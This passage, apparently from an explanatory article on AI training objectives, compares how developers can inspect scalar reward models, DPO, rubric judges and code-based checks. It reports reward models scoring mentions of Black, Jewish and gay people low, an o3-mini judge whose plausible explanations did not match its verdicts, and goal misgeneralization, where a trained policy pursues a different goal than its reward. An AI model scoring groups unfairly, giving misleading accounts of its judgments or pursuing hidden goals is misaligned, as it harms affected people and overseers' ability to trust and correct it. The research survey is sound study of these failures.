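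A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder". Its lowest-scoring words included "killers" and "massacres", but also "pathologist" and "blacks". In tests with longer responses, the models also gave systematically low scores to references to some groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of harmlessness training. If labelers mostly see a group's name in hateful text and mark that text down, a reward model may learn to mark down the name.

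Scores also differed considerably between models, even those from the same developer with similar training. A developer therefore can't assume that two reward models with similar benchmark scores will train a policy toward the same values. All ten models overvalued common words. Their scores distinguished more finely among positive words than negative ones when the researchers asked for the greatest thing, and the pattern reversed when they asked a negative question.

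One-word answers are very different from the conversations these models normally score, so a low score for a word doesn't prove that a policy would treat people badly. But the researchers found similar biases when they extended the search to longer sequences. They also tried replacing the reward scores with the probabilities that fine-tuned language models gave to the same one-word answers. These mostly reflected how common the words are, with "The" and "A" near the top. The researchers acknowledge that a different prompt might have worked better. Still, the reward models were easier to interpret in this experiment, which supports Lambert.

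Developers lose some of this when the objective and the policy share weights. They can test a separate reward model for a bias before any policy trains against it, and replace it if it fails. With DPO, the objective exists only once the policy is trained, so before then they can inspect only the preference data. When a model judges its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 does, every update that changes its writing can also change its judging, so a test of the judge at the start of training may no longer hold by the end.

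| Source of the reward | Where the objective is | What developers can test before the policy trains | How they can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A separate network | The finished scorer | Collect comparisons and retrain it |
| DPO | The policy and its reference | The preference data | Change the data and retrain the policy |
| Rubric with a separate judge | Text and the judge's weights | Both the text and the judge | Edit the text or replace the judge |
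| Rubric with the policy as judge | Text and the policy's weights | The text and the first version of the judge | Edit the text or retrain the policy |
| Program's check | Code | The code | Edit the code |

Unlike a scalar reward model, a rubric lets a reader see what the developer asked for and object to it without running thousands of test inputs. But the judge still has to interpret the rubric, and its written explanation may not reliably show how it does so. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, o3-mini's reasons looked plausible until someone compared them with the answers. Narrow criteria help because a person can check a verdict on one item much faster than a verdict on a whole answer.

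On this measure, RLVR keeps more of the original design than DPO does. A checking program is separate from the policy, and anyone who can read code can see exactly what earns a reward. They still have to notice what the code leaves out, as in Tan's experiments with formal verification.

Separation has a limit that applies to every row of the table. As Byrnes points out, a system can learn a goal that differs from its reward, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. In his example, many people avoid an addictive drug, even though it would feel rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted, so their plans don't simply follow the brain's reward signal. A trained policy could likewise score well throughout training and pursue a different goal in a new situation. Examining a reward model shows researchers what training encouraged, but they have to examine the policy to find out what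 it learned.
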